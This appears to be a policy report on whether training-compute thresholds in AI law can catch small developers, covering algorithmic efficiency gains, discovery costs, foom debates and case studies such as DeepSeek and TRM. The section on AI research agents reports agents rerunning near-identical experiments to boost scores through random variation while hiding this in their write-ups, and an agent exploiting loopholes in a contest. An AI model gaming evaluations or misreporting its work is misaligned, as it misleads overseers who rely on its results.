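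The team's sensitivity test supports this objection. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% narrower or wider, with the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860. Better tuning might also shrink the gap, since few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs well. The total of 3,360 is therefore a weak basis for any calculation. The finding that most of the gain depends on scale is more reliable, because the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain throughout the test.

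Some later evidence suggests that the study understates scale dependence. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay, cites one paper that puts the gain from mixture-of-experts at 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and another that puts it at 20-fold at 10^20. The estimates differ, but in both papers the gain keeps growing with compute. The essay also suggests that reinforcement learning, which the MIT experiments left out, may work poorly below a certain model size. A model has to solve a problem some of the time before a reward can reinforce the solution. No one has measured how this effect varies with compute.

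### Methods that work in small models

Some methods help at small scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts well-known methods into "compute-dependent" advances, which help mainly in large runs, and "compute-independent" ones, which help at any size. Using figures from the original papers, it estimates compute-dependent gains of 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer and 7- to 11-fold for mixture-of-experts, and compute-independent gains of about 1.7-fold each for rotary encoding and layer normalisation. Josephson, a member of the team, guesses in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that compute-dependent advances account for about 99% of the cumulative gain.

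The team then trained small versions of GPT-2 at two sizes. A gain below 1 means that the method wasted compute.

| Method | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
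| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The results fit the two classes only loosely. The compute-dependent methods improved with model size but never became useful, so the experiment didn't reach the scale at which they are supposed to help. The combined gain from the compute-independent methods halved when the model roughly doubled in size, although it should be about the same at any scale. The runs were also short, at 50,000 steps when full training takes about 600,000. Still, the results show that a team with very little hardware can get a two- to threefold gain from published methods.

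FlashAttention speeds up training by rearranging the same arithmetic to suit the chip's memory. The FLOP count doesn't change, so a compute threshold cannot detect the gain. FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. A small developer renting chips by the hour could use the saving to train with more compute.

Better data may help small runs more than any change to the model. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one openly published training recipe and one public data collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with different combinations of recipe and data. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest data gave a 12-fold gain. Together they gave about a 15-fold gain over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Anyone can download these collections, so a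 small developer can benefit without discovering anything. The benefit may fade in larger runs, because large models have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too, and filtering leaves less text to train on. Patel and Han tested only ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, so the 12-fold figure may not apply to programming or scientific reasoning.

### What discovery has cost

The record favours small teams more on the separate question of whether they can find a new method. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used to pre-train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total compute of its experiments and the speed of the hardware. The table shows a selection, with hardware speed converted to the equivalent number of NVIDIA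 H100 chips, at roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second each.

| Innovation | Year | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100s | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | Under 0.1 | Industry |
| RMSNorm, a form of normalisation | 2019 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 | Academic |
| PTD-P, a way of splitting training across many chips | 2021 | Negligible | 480 | Industry |
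| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 | Academic |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | Unknown | Industry |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | Unknown | Industry |

Of the 36 methods, multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once, used the most compute, about a twenty-sixth of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A law with that threshold therefore wouldn't have covered the published experiments behind any of these methods.

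Barnett also considered much stricter limits. Capping total operations at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out about half of the innovations, as would capping hardware at eight H100s. Nine of the 36 used almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be proven without a full training run. However, several of those nine needed hundreds of chips for a short time.

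These counts leave out failed experiments and later tests of whether a method works at scale, so the compute actually used was higher. But researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly, so the amount used isn't the minimum needed. The list covers only methods that two well-resourced companies chose to adopt and describe, and it includes nothing from post-training or from the closed laboratories.

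Discoveries that needed little compute also didn't necessarily come from small teams. Only seven of the 36 came from academic groups, and the rest came from industry. A researcher at a large company may use very little compute on a given paper but still benefit from expert colleagues and the company's ability to fund many failed attempts.

Discovering algorithmic innovations is getting more expensive. The compute used to develop them grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that needed almost none. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP. At the rental price assumed earlier for the small team's training run, those seven would have cost between about $300,000 and $1.7 million each. If the trend continues, Barnett expects the median innovation to take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, which would cost about $4.4 million at the same price. A well-funded start-up could pay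 for one experiment of that size, but not for dozens of failed ones.

A small team might also run the right experiment and not recognise the result. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method whose gains depend on scale can look modest or even harmful in small tests. The Transformer is a partial counterexample. Its inventors trained it on a single machine with eight chips, and it already beat the best rivals with about a twentieth of their compute, although most of its value appeared later.

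According to Josephson, Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress, objects that scientists can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects and more than most independent researchers can get. Sanderson and colleagues point out that large laboratories also have an advantage with methods that work at any size, because they can test many more of them. A small team can make a large discovery, but on this evidence a large laboratory is more likely to make it first.

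### Why the largest developers usually arrive first

If a small team discovers a method, others may soon use it too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of efficiency gains. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget, including the largest, buys better performance. The paper adapts both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020), which dealt with gains in how much a model learns from limited data.

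If every developer has the same methods, they reach any new capability in order of budget, from the leading laboratory to mid-sized companies to individuals. By the time a small team can build a model with a dangerous capability, the leader has had one for some time and has moved on to something stronger. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers addresses the most severe risks, at least for a time, and that governments should use that time to prepare for smaller developers reaching the same capabilities.

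The formula in the previous section gives the delay, which is the time it takes for the compute needed to fall from the amount the leader has to the amount the small team has. In the invented example from the first section, the leading laboratory has 80 times the small team's compute, so the delay is 1.9 years if r is 10 and 1.5 years if r is 20.

Pilz and colleagues expect the real gap to be wider than their simple model implies. Leaders have increased their spending faster than anyone else. They also hire many of the best researchers and now publish much less about their methods, so new ideas reach others mainly through leaks, job changes and independent rediscovery. Improvements that help more at larger scales would widen the gap further. If a new method's gain grew with compute as the Transformer's did, a 60-fold gain for the leader would be only about 11-fold for the small team.

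### Where the order breaks down

A secret method could let the small team overtake a leader with 80 times its compute, but only if the team's methods were more than 80 times as efficient as the leader's. In a passage Josephson quotes, Dario Amodei writes that leading companies regularly find gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and once in a while 10-fold. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the Transformer gave a 20- to 50-fold gain. A secret gain of that size would still not close the gap, and combining several discoveries usually yields less than the product of their individual gains.

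But the small team doesn't have to come first to cause harm. At an r of 10, a secret 10-fold gain would cut its delay from 1.9 years to about eleven months. Officials who had planned on the longer delay would lose about half their preparation time.

A more ordinary failure is that the leading developer has the capability and doesn't know it. Pilz and colleagues note that developers who don't test rigorously may miss some of what their models can do, and the danger may come to light only after many people have access. The leader still reaches the capability first, but nobody gets a warning. Testing by the largest developers therefore also matters for small-developer risk, because it is how a government would learn what cheaper models will be able to do in a year or two.

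The argument also assumes that dangerous capabilities appear in large general-purpose models. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousand times less than GPT-3 and a hundred thousand times less than the European threshold. A specialised model that helped someone design a pathogen might need about as little compute. The developers of large general-purpose models would not necessarily build one first, and the American statutes would not cover it however much compute it used, because they define a frontier model as general-purpose.

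The delay also disappears if a leading developer releases a model's weights or someone steals them. A small developer can then start from the finished model and needs no algorithmic gain.

Finally, the order depends on leaders being free to use their compute. A ban on training above some threshold would keep the largest developers just below it, while smaller ones could continue to scale up. With a ban at 10^25 FLOP, the small team in the example would have half the compute of the largest lawful run, so a secret gain of slightly more than 2-fold would put it ahead. A threshold that only triggers scrutiny doesn't narrow the gap in this way.

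Being first matters less where a stronger model gives little protection against a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a leading laboratory could use its best model to find and fix software flaws before others could exploit them with less capable models. This may not work in biology, because even a laboratory with an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

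### Slow progress in small models, fast catch-up

The small-scale experiments point to progress of less than twofold a year, while the previous section settled on 10- to 20-fold for catching up with an existing model. These figures are compatible, partly because "small" means something different in each case. An A100 chip at full speed performs 10^16 operations in about half a minute and 10^19 in nine hours. The small team in the example trains with 5 × 10^24, nearly 400 times the compute that Gundlach and colleagues took as typical of notable models in 2023. It can already benefit greatly from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling. The finding that small players gain little from algorithms applies most strongly to hobbyists and many academics. A company with $22 million to spend on a training run would miss out mainly on future methods that help only at larger scales.

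The rest of the difference comes from savings that the MIT experiments didn't measure. They held the data fixed and left out distillation and reinforcement learning, but a developer catching up can use better data and both of these methods. Ho observes in the Epoch AI review that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that more easily than scale-dependent methods do. Smaller developers can also benefit from better data, particularly when a stronger model is available to generate it.

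Some proposals would cap the size of training runs, for example at an international limit of 10^24 FLOP. Forethought concludes that if most past gains needed growing compute, such a cap would stay effective for longer than a steady threefold yearly improvement implies, and the case for also restricting research would be weaker. This follows for methods that help only above the cap. But 10^24 FLOP is far above the scale at which the Transformer became valuable, so developers below the cap would keep the largest gains on record. They could also keep improving their data and learning from existing models. Over time, they would lose the supply of stronger new models to copy, and their progress would depend more on what they could discover in experiments below the cap.

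## Judging whether a gain could come as a sudden jump

A well-funded start-up could pay for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $4.4 million. To match a model that a leading laboratory trained with 10^26 FLOP, it would need a hundredfold gain in algorithmic efficiency over the methods the laboratory already uses.

One discovery doesn't have to supply the whole hundredfold, because ordinary progress does part of the work. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the extra jump, J, that the developer needs to match the larger model within t years is

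J = (10^26 / 10^24) / r^t = 100 / r^t

With a yearly review like California's, t is 1, so J is 33 if r is 3, 10 if r is 10, and 5 if r is 20. The last two values of J are probably somewhat low, because catch-up rates already include some past jumps, such as the arrival of reasoning models. Even so, a gain much smaller than a hundredfold could use up a hundredfold margin between two reviews.

### Four past advances

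| Advance | First publication | Effect on leading models | Estimated gain | Who could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017, Google | One to three years: GPT and BERT in 2018, GPT-3 in 2020 | About 77-fold at 2017 compute | Google and OpenAI |
| Chinchilla scaling | March 2022, DeepMind | At once in DeepMind's own model; 11 months to Meta's LLaMA | 3.7-fold at 2023 compute | Laboratories with very large training runs |
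| Mixture-of-experts | January 2017 in its modern form, Google | About seven years to Google's Gemini 1.5 | 2-fold, or 7- to 20-fold in later estimates | Google first, then other large developers |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Precursors from 2022 | At once in OpenAI's o1, September 2024; four months to DeepSeek-R1 | About 10-fold on some tests | OpenAI, then DeepSeek |

None of these gave a hundredfold gain when it appeared. The Transformer comes closest, with a gain of about 77-fold over the LSTM in the extrapolation from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Developers got that gain slowly because it grew with the size of their training runs, and the compute used to train notable models was growing about 4.1-fold a year.

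This history offers only limited reassurance, because nobody in 2017 was training language models with 10^24 FLOP, so nobody could have had the full benefit at once. Today a start-up can train at that scale. If someone found a method that beat the Transformer by as much as the Transformer beats the LSTM, the same extrapolation implies a gain of more than a hundredfold in the first full-sized run. The leading laboratories would gain even more, but only once they had the method too.

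Chinchilla scaling was easy to apply, since a developer only had to train a smaller model on more text. But the older scaling rule was close to correct for small runs and wasteful only for large ones, so the correction mostly helped developers who were already spending heavily. Mixture-of-experts models took much longer to spread, partly because early versions were hard to train stably.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning comes closest of the four to a sudden jump. Researchers had published related methods, but outsiders learned how well the approach worked at scale only when OpenAI released a finished model. Ho's tenfold estimate equals the J that a small developer needs when r is 10. So a jump of about the right size has happened at least once, though it came first at a leading laboratory, which applied the method to an already strong model.

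### Byrnes's small-team scenario

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, expects a far larger jump. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that large language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He argues that a different kind of learning algorithm will, and that a small group could build it. "Foom" is slang for an AI system going from unimpressive to superintelligent in a very short time.

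Byrnes's argument starts from the human cortex, described as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, simple enough for a fairly small genome to specify. People used it, without any redesign, to invent farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how it works, so at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

Byrnes guesses that training such a system to human level would take something like one consumer gaming chip and a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models published that year, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A thousandth of that is about 1/4,000 of the European threshold. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could use the method once it was known.

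He also expects very little warning. He estimates that going from the new approach's first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two years. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. By the time it was useful, most of the difficult work would be done. It would also need so little compute that its developers would have no pressing need for revenue, and they might never release an early version.

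Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is the best-known critic of this kind of scenario. Byrnes presents him as arguing that AI systems would have advantages such as speed and easy copying before they reached human-level ability, and that these would compensate for other weaknesses and make progress gradual. Byrnes replies that gradual progress requires a bottleneck that lets a system be impressive but keeps it short of superintelligence despite hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't see what that would be. This is a fair challenge, but his failure to identify a bottleneck is weak evidence that there isn't one, because nobody has built the technology yet.

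Readers raised more specific objections in the discussion under *Foom & Doom 1*. One pointed out that several rival designs, including Mamba and xLSTM, match the Transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that they share a limit and that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the limit may come from the general approach these designs share, which is close to Byrnes's view. A third objected that a gaming chip has too little memory. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing even one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of such a chip. Comparing connections to parameters is very rough, but Byrnes doesn't defend his compute estimate in the essay and refers readers to earlier work.

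The scenario gives a drafter no reason to prefer one threshold to another. If Byrnes is right, lowering the American threshold from 10^26 to 10^24 would catch nothing extra. He considers even full government knowledge of every giant data centre "only marginally helpful".

### Many small gains

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued against such scenarios since a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of them. Hanson holds that most of the value of innovation in almost any field comes from many small improvements by many organisations, and he sees no good reason to expect AI to be an exception. A team with one excellent idea would still depend on thousands of improvements by others, so it couldn't pull far ahead.

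Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies where someone could make a fortune. His counterexamples are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

The measured history of language models only partly supports Hanson. Most of the improvements that the MIT team tested gave less than a twofold gain each. But on a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of the total gain that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reconstructs for 2023 budgets. Their effect looked smooth because budgets grew steadily.

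| | Byrnes | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the decisive advance | Possibly a small, little-known group | Many organisations, each contributing a part |
| Size of the largest gains | A thousandfold or more | Small compared with everyone else's combined |
| Warning | Two years at most, perhaps none | Years of useful but imperfect systems |
| What would count against the view | Language models that run ambitious projects unaided, or a brain-like system that stays mediocre for years | One method that gives a hundredfold gain at fixed compute, found by a team with few outside contributions |

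Byrnes's example of such a project is founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. He also predicted that language models would remain research aids, like programming tools, and never become autonomous researchers.

An autonomous AI researcher would disprove that prediction but would not settle whether a much more efficient learning algorithm exists. If one exists, the best-funded laboratories would be most likely to find it first, because they have the strongest models to search with.

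### How well AI does AI research

AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could weaken Hanson's argument by letting a few people do the work of many. Two studies from 2026 tested whether agents can produce new research ideas.

Epoch AI gave AI agents a problem that people had recently solved with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), without showing them the solution (Owen, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026; summarised under the same title in Owen and Bye, 2026). SDPO trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch told the agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that beat a strong baseline. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

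On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but this fell to 15% after correcting for its method slowing training and for improvements outside the task's scope. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score through random variation, and their write-ups largely hid this. Two newer models didn't fully solve the task either, although they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Owen and Bye note that this suggests implementing ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

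In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a less defined task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and additional chip time to write a paper on each. The original researchers graded the results on a six-point scale, giving one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

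The agents handled all the engineering, including fixing broken chip environments and running hundreds of experiments. They also proposed hypotheses much like the researchers' own early ones, but dropped them after small, weak tests and rarely started again. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

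Both studies are small. Epoch AI's study compares agents with a single human method, and Kirgis and colleagues used two papers, with graders who knew that an AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon reach runaway self-improvement. They also mention that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the model's result in Epoch AI's test may understate what an unrestricted model could do.

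The choice of task is a more important limit for thresholds. Agents do much better when a computer can score every attempt, as it can when the goal is to "reach this loss with less compute". Kirgis and colleagues list several such successes, including an automated search that beat the human record for training a small GPT-2-style model quickly. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a July 2026 post, reports that Fable 5 set a new record in a similar contest to train an image classifier on one A100 chip, and also exploited loopholes in the task.

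The gains that agents find this way tend to be small. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose agents improved a small model by adjusting the constants in its optimiser and similar settings. Karpathy called the adjustments real but not yet groundbreaking. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI that there is little evidence that AI produces insights that change a field. Hanson would expect small gains like these, but at a faster pace.

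The failures in the two tests may not last long. OpenAI reported in July that Sol had carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from a prompt that The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* calls fairly underspecified. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a September survey, concluded that AI systems can improve their own methods of improvement in limited settings, but that no study yet establishes reliably accelerating self-improvement. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development are rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

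### Why experiments still need compute

Better agents would give a small team more labour but no more chips. How much that helps depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. Economists often describe this with a formula such as

R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is the rate of research progress, L is research labour (human or AI), and K is the compute available for experiments. All three start at 1. The number ρ sets how easily labour and compute can replace each other, and lower values make this harder.

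Suppose AI multiplies labour by a million while compute stays the same. If ρ is close to 0, the formula becomes the square root of L × K, and research goes a thousand times faster. If ρ is −1, research only doubles in speed, because researchers spend nearly all their time waiting for experiments. Ho and Whitfill pose the same question about a million AI researchers in a post for Epoch AI. They say the debate rests on weaker data than most people realise, and they recommend running experiments to settle it.

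If compute is the bottleneck, cheap AI labour increases the advantage of larger developers. Once every developer has as many agents as it can use, progress is proportional to experimental compute (K), so a team with a hundredth of a laboratory's experimental compute does about a hundredth of the research. If labour easily replaces compute, the small team does better, but the laboratory can also afford more agents and has stronger unreleased models.

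Realistic experiments take a lot of compute. OpenRSI, which is building a benchmark for AI research agents, budgets 18,432 H100-hours for one run at a pre-training task with models of up to about 2.5 billion parameters. Its main post-training task takes 20,864 H100-hours, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP if the chips run at 40% of full speed. A developer with 10^24 FLOP could do about 33 runs of that size if it saved no compute for the final model. Running the agents also costs money. In the rerun by Kirgis and colleagues, Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days, a pace of roughly $500,000 a year.

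The compute argument is weak against Byrnes, though, because the experiments in his scenario also need little compute. The argument applies to improvements in the current kind of model, especially those whose value appears only in large runs.

For a small team with access to strong models, the most likely route to a jump is therefore to find many small gains quickly. Ten improvements of 1.2-fold each would multiply to 6.2, enough to reach J if r is 20. Combined gains usually fall short of the product, and with the same shortfall as in the MIT experiments, the total would be about 3.4. The leading laboratories can run the same search, so they would soon have many of these gains too.

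Training-compute thresholds would miss such a search because the US statutes count only the operations that go into a model, not the agents' inference compute or the failed experiments. Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone, on a cluster of only a few chips, even if training the model took 10,000 chips or more. A company that sells access to its models can restrict this use, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but a developer loses that control once it publishes a model's weights.

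## Testing the thresholds against models already built

Several developers have already built models that get unusually strong results from little training compute, and commentators have used them to argue that compute thresholds no longer work. Four questions help to judge each case:

- **Was the developer small?** Its compute and spending both have to be far below those of the leading laboratories.
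- **Was the gain general?** A method that helps with one kind of puzzle doesn't bring a developer closer to a model that can plan an attack.
- **Was it faster than the trend?** The yardstick is the 10- to 20-fold yearly fall in compute that a developer can expect when catching up with an existing model.
- **Did the legal line miss the model?** Being below the line isn't enough. The model must also be dangerous, or at least among the most capable of its time.

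### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model based on V3, a month later. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Counting all 671 billion parameters, instead of only those active for each token, would give 6 × 10^25 operations and wrongly place V3 above the European threshold. The hardware figures support the lower number. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million hours of pre-training on NVIDIA H800 chips, so the lower number implies that each chip ran at about a third of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic.

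Newspapers widely quoted a training cost of $5.6 million. DeepSeek's technical report calculates this by multiplying 2.79 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, and states that it excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the price of the chips. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent, a hedge fund, had about 50,000 chips of the same generation and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. If that is roughly right, DeepSeek had far fewer resources than the leading American laboratories but was not a small team. The server spending alone would exceed the $1 billion at which the FRONTIER Act's lowest spending tier begins.

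Whether V3 beat the trend depends on which earlier model it is compared with. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before V3, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. V3 matched or beat it on most tests with less than a tenth of that, which works out to a 350-fold yearly fall in the compute needed for similar performance. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released 21 months before V3, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. V3 was better with a sixth of the compute, which implies a fall of at least threefold a year. The 350-fold figure mostly reflects how much compute Meta used.

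A reader raised the same problem with MIRI's catch-up analysis, arguing that Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 drove its high rates. The reply was that Llama was not the most influential model at the score level in question, and that even without Grok 3, the compute needed to reach that score fell about 3,000-fold a year. A rate that extreme mostly confirms that the individual trend lines are fragile. Dario Amodei described DeepSeek's V3 as an expected point on an existing curve of falling costs. He had an interest in saying so because he heads a rival company, but the comparison with GPT-4 is consistent with his claim.

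R1 is the harder case for the thresholds. DeepSeek later reported that turning V3 into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of what V3 had taken. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, then one of the world's best models, on mathematics and programming. Both thresholds arguably should have caught R1 based on its capability alone, but neither would have, even if the laws had been in force. The European duties for such models began only in August 2025, and California had not yet passed SB 53.

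### Learning from a stronger model, and thinking for longer

R1 also shows how distillation works in ordinary development. DeepSeek used its models to write about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions, and fine-tuned several open models from Alibaba and Meta on them. One of these, based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same base model, the resulting model solved 47%.

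If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model saw each twice, the fine-tuning took

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP

That is less than a two-thousandth of V3's training compute, and would cost about $7,000 at the rental rate assumed earlier for the small team. But Alibaba had already used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train the base model. Even if a regulator counted both that run and all of V3's training toward the distilled model, the total would be about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the European threshold.

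Reasoning models such as R1 also need more inference compute. A 10,000-token answer from R1 takes about 7 × 10^14 FLOP, at about 2 operations per active parameter for each token. A developer can also generate many answers to the same question. R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, solved 71% of the competition problems on a single attempt and 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers. The second method used 64 times the inference compute but no extra training compute, so both results fall on the same side of any training-compute threshold.

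Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while overall computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Inference compute still limits a small team, however. Generating 64 answers to every question takes 64 times as much chip time as generating one, and a large operation run this way would soon cost more than the training did.

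### Open-weight models of 2026

Since R1, other Chinese companies have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developers often publish enough information to estimate training compute. The table gives estimates from the same formula for three of these models, all from the first half of 2026.

| Model | Developer | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
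|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 32 billion | About 30 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 49 billion | At least 32 trillion | 9.4 × 10^24 |

All three models are far below the American threshold, but V4-Pro may already be above the European one. Another 6% of compute after pre-training would take it over 10^25. Training R1 added about 5% to V3's compute, at a time when developers used much less compute for reinforcement learning than they do now. Whether V4-Pro crossed the threshold can't be determined from the published numbers.

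These developers are not small either. Moonshot raised about $1 billion in a single round in 2024, and Zhipu raised more than $500 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They also did not escape the threshold by using less and less compute. DeepSeek's flagship model used almost three times as much in 2026 as in 2024. The company combined efficiency gains with more compute to build a better model, which is consistent with the performance effect described in an earlier section.

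DeepSeek described V4-Pro as some months behind the leading closed models. If that is right, the model fits the usual pattern, in which the best-funded laboratories reach a capability first. It still poses a problem for a fixed threshold, because a model months behind the frontier can be well ahead of anything that existed when legislators set it.

### A puzzle solver with seven million parameters

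The most extreme example of a small model doing well came from a small project. In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, published the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has about 7 million parameters, roughly a five-thousandth of the number V3 uses for each token. TRM scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, two collections of visual puzzles designed to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. R1 scored about 16% and 1%.

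TRM gets its results by running a very small, two-layer network many times, which gives it the depth that a large model gets from many different layers. It keeps a draft answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. In each cycle, the network updates the notes several times, using the puzzle and the current draft, and then uses the notes to revise the draft. TRM repeats this cycle until it settles on an answer or reaches a limit.

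Training for the ARC puzzles took about three days on four H100 chips. In that time the chips could perform at most about 10^21 operations, one ten-thousandth of the European threshold. The 6ND formula would give far too low a figure, because it assumes that the model uses each parameter once per token, while TRM uses each one many times. A regulator who relied on published parameter counts would underestimate the compute of any model built this way.

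TRM did better than R1 on these puzzles with less than a three-thousandth of the compute. The two can be compared on almost no other task, because TRM treats each puzzle as a grid of symbols to fill in and needs separate training for each type. It can't hold a conversation, write a program or explain a laboratory procedure. Its compute-equivalent gain, g, is therefore enormous but meaningful only for this narrow family of tasks.

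TRM is therefore no evidence that a threshold has missed a dangerous model. It does show that one researcher can find a large gain very cheaply, but the small-team scenario also requires a method that gives a similar gain in a general-purpose model, which TRM does not provide. Drafters would have more reason to take notice if a recursive language model matched ordinary ones many times its size across a broad range of tests.

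### Most Claude models are below the American line

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people outside the company generally overestimated how much compute it used. Most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that some took much less. McCandlish attributed many of the recent improvements to better algorithms.

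The figure seems to cover everything that SB 53 counts. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run. A low figure for pre-training alone could leave out a great deal of later training. Anthropic also published its pre-training loss curve that day, but *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that the curve doesn't reflect reinforcement learning.

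In 2025 Anthropic told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. It said future models would be much bigger. That October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models from any developer exceeded California's threshold. Many people presumably expected most leading models to pass it within a year or so, but Anthropic's, at least, did not.

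McCandlish didn't name the models. In a comment under the LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov, who regularly estimates the size of leading models, guesses that several versions of Claude Opus are below 10^26 and the larger Mythos and Fable models are above it. Nesov had earlier estimated the initial training of the Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26, so the disclosure means even careful outsiders can be wrong by a factor of three or more.

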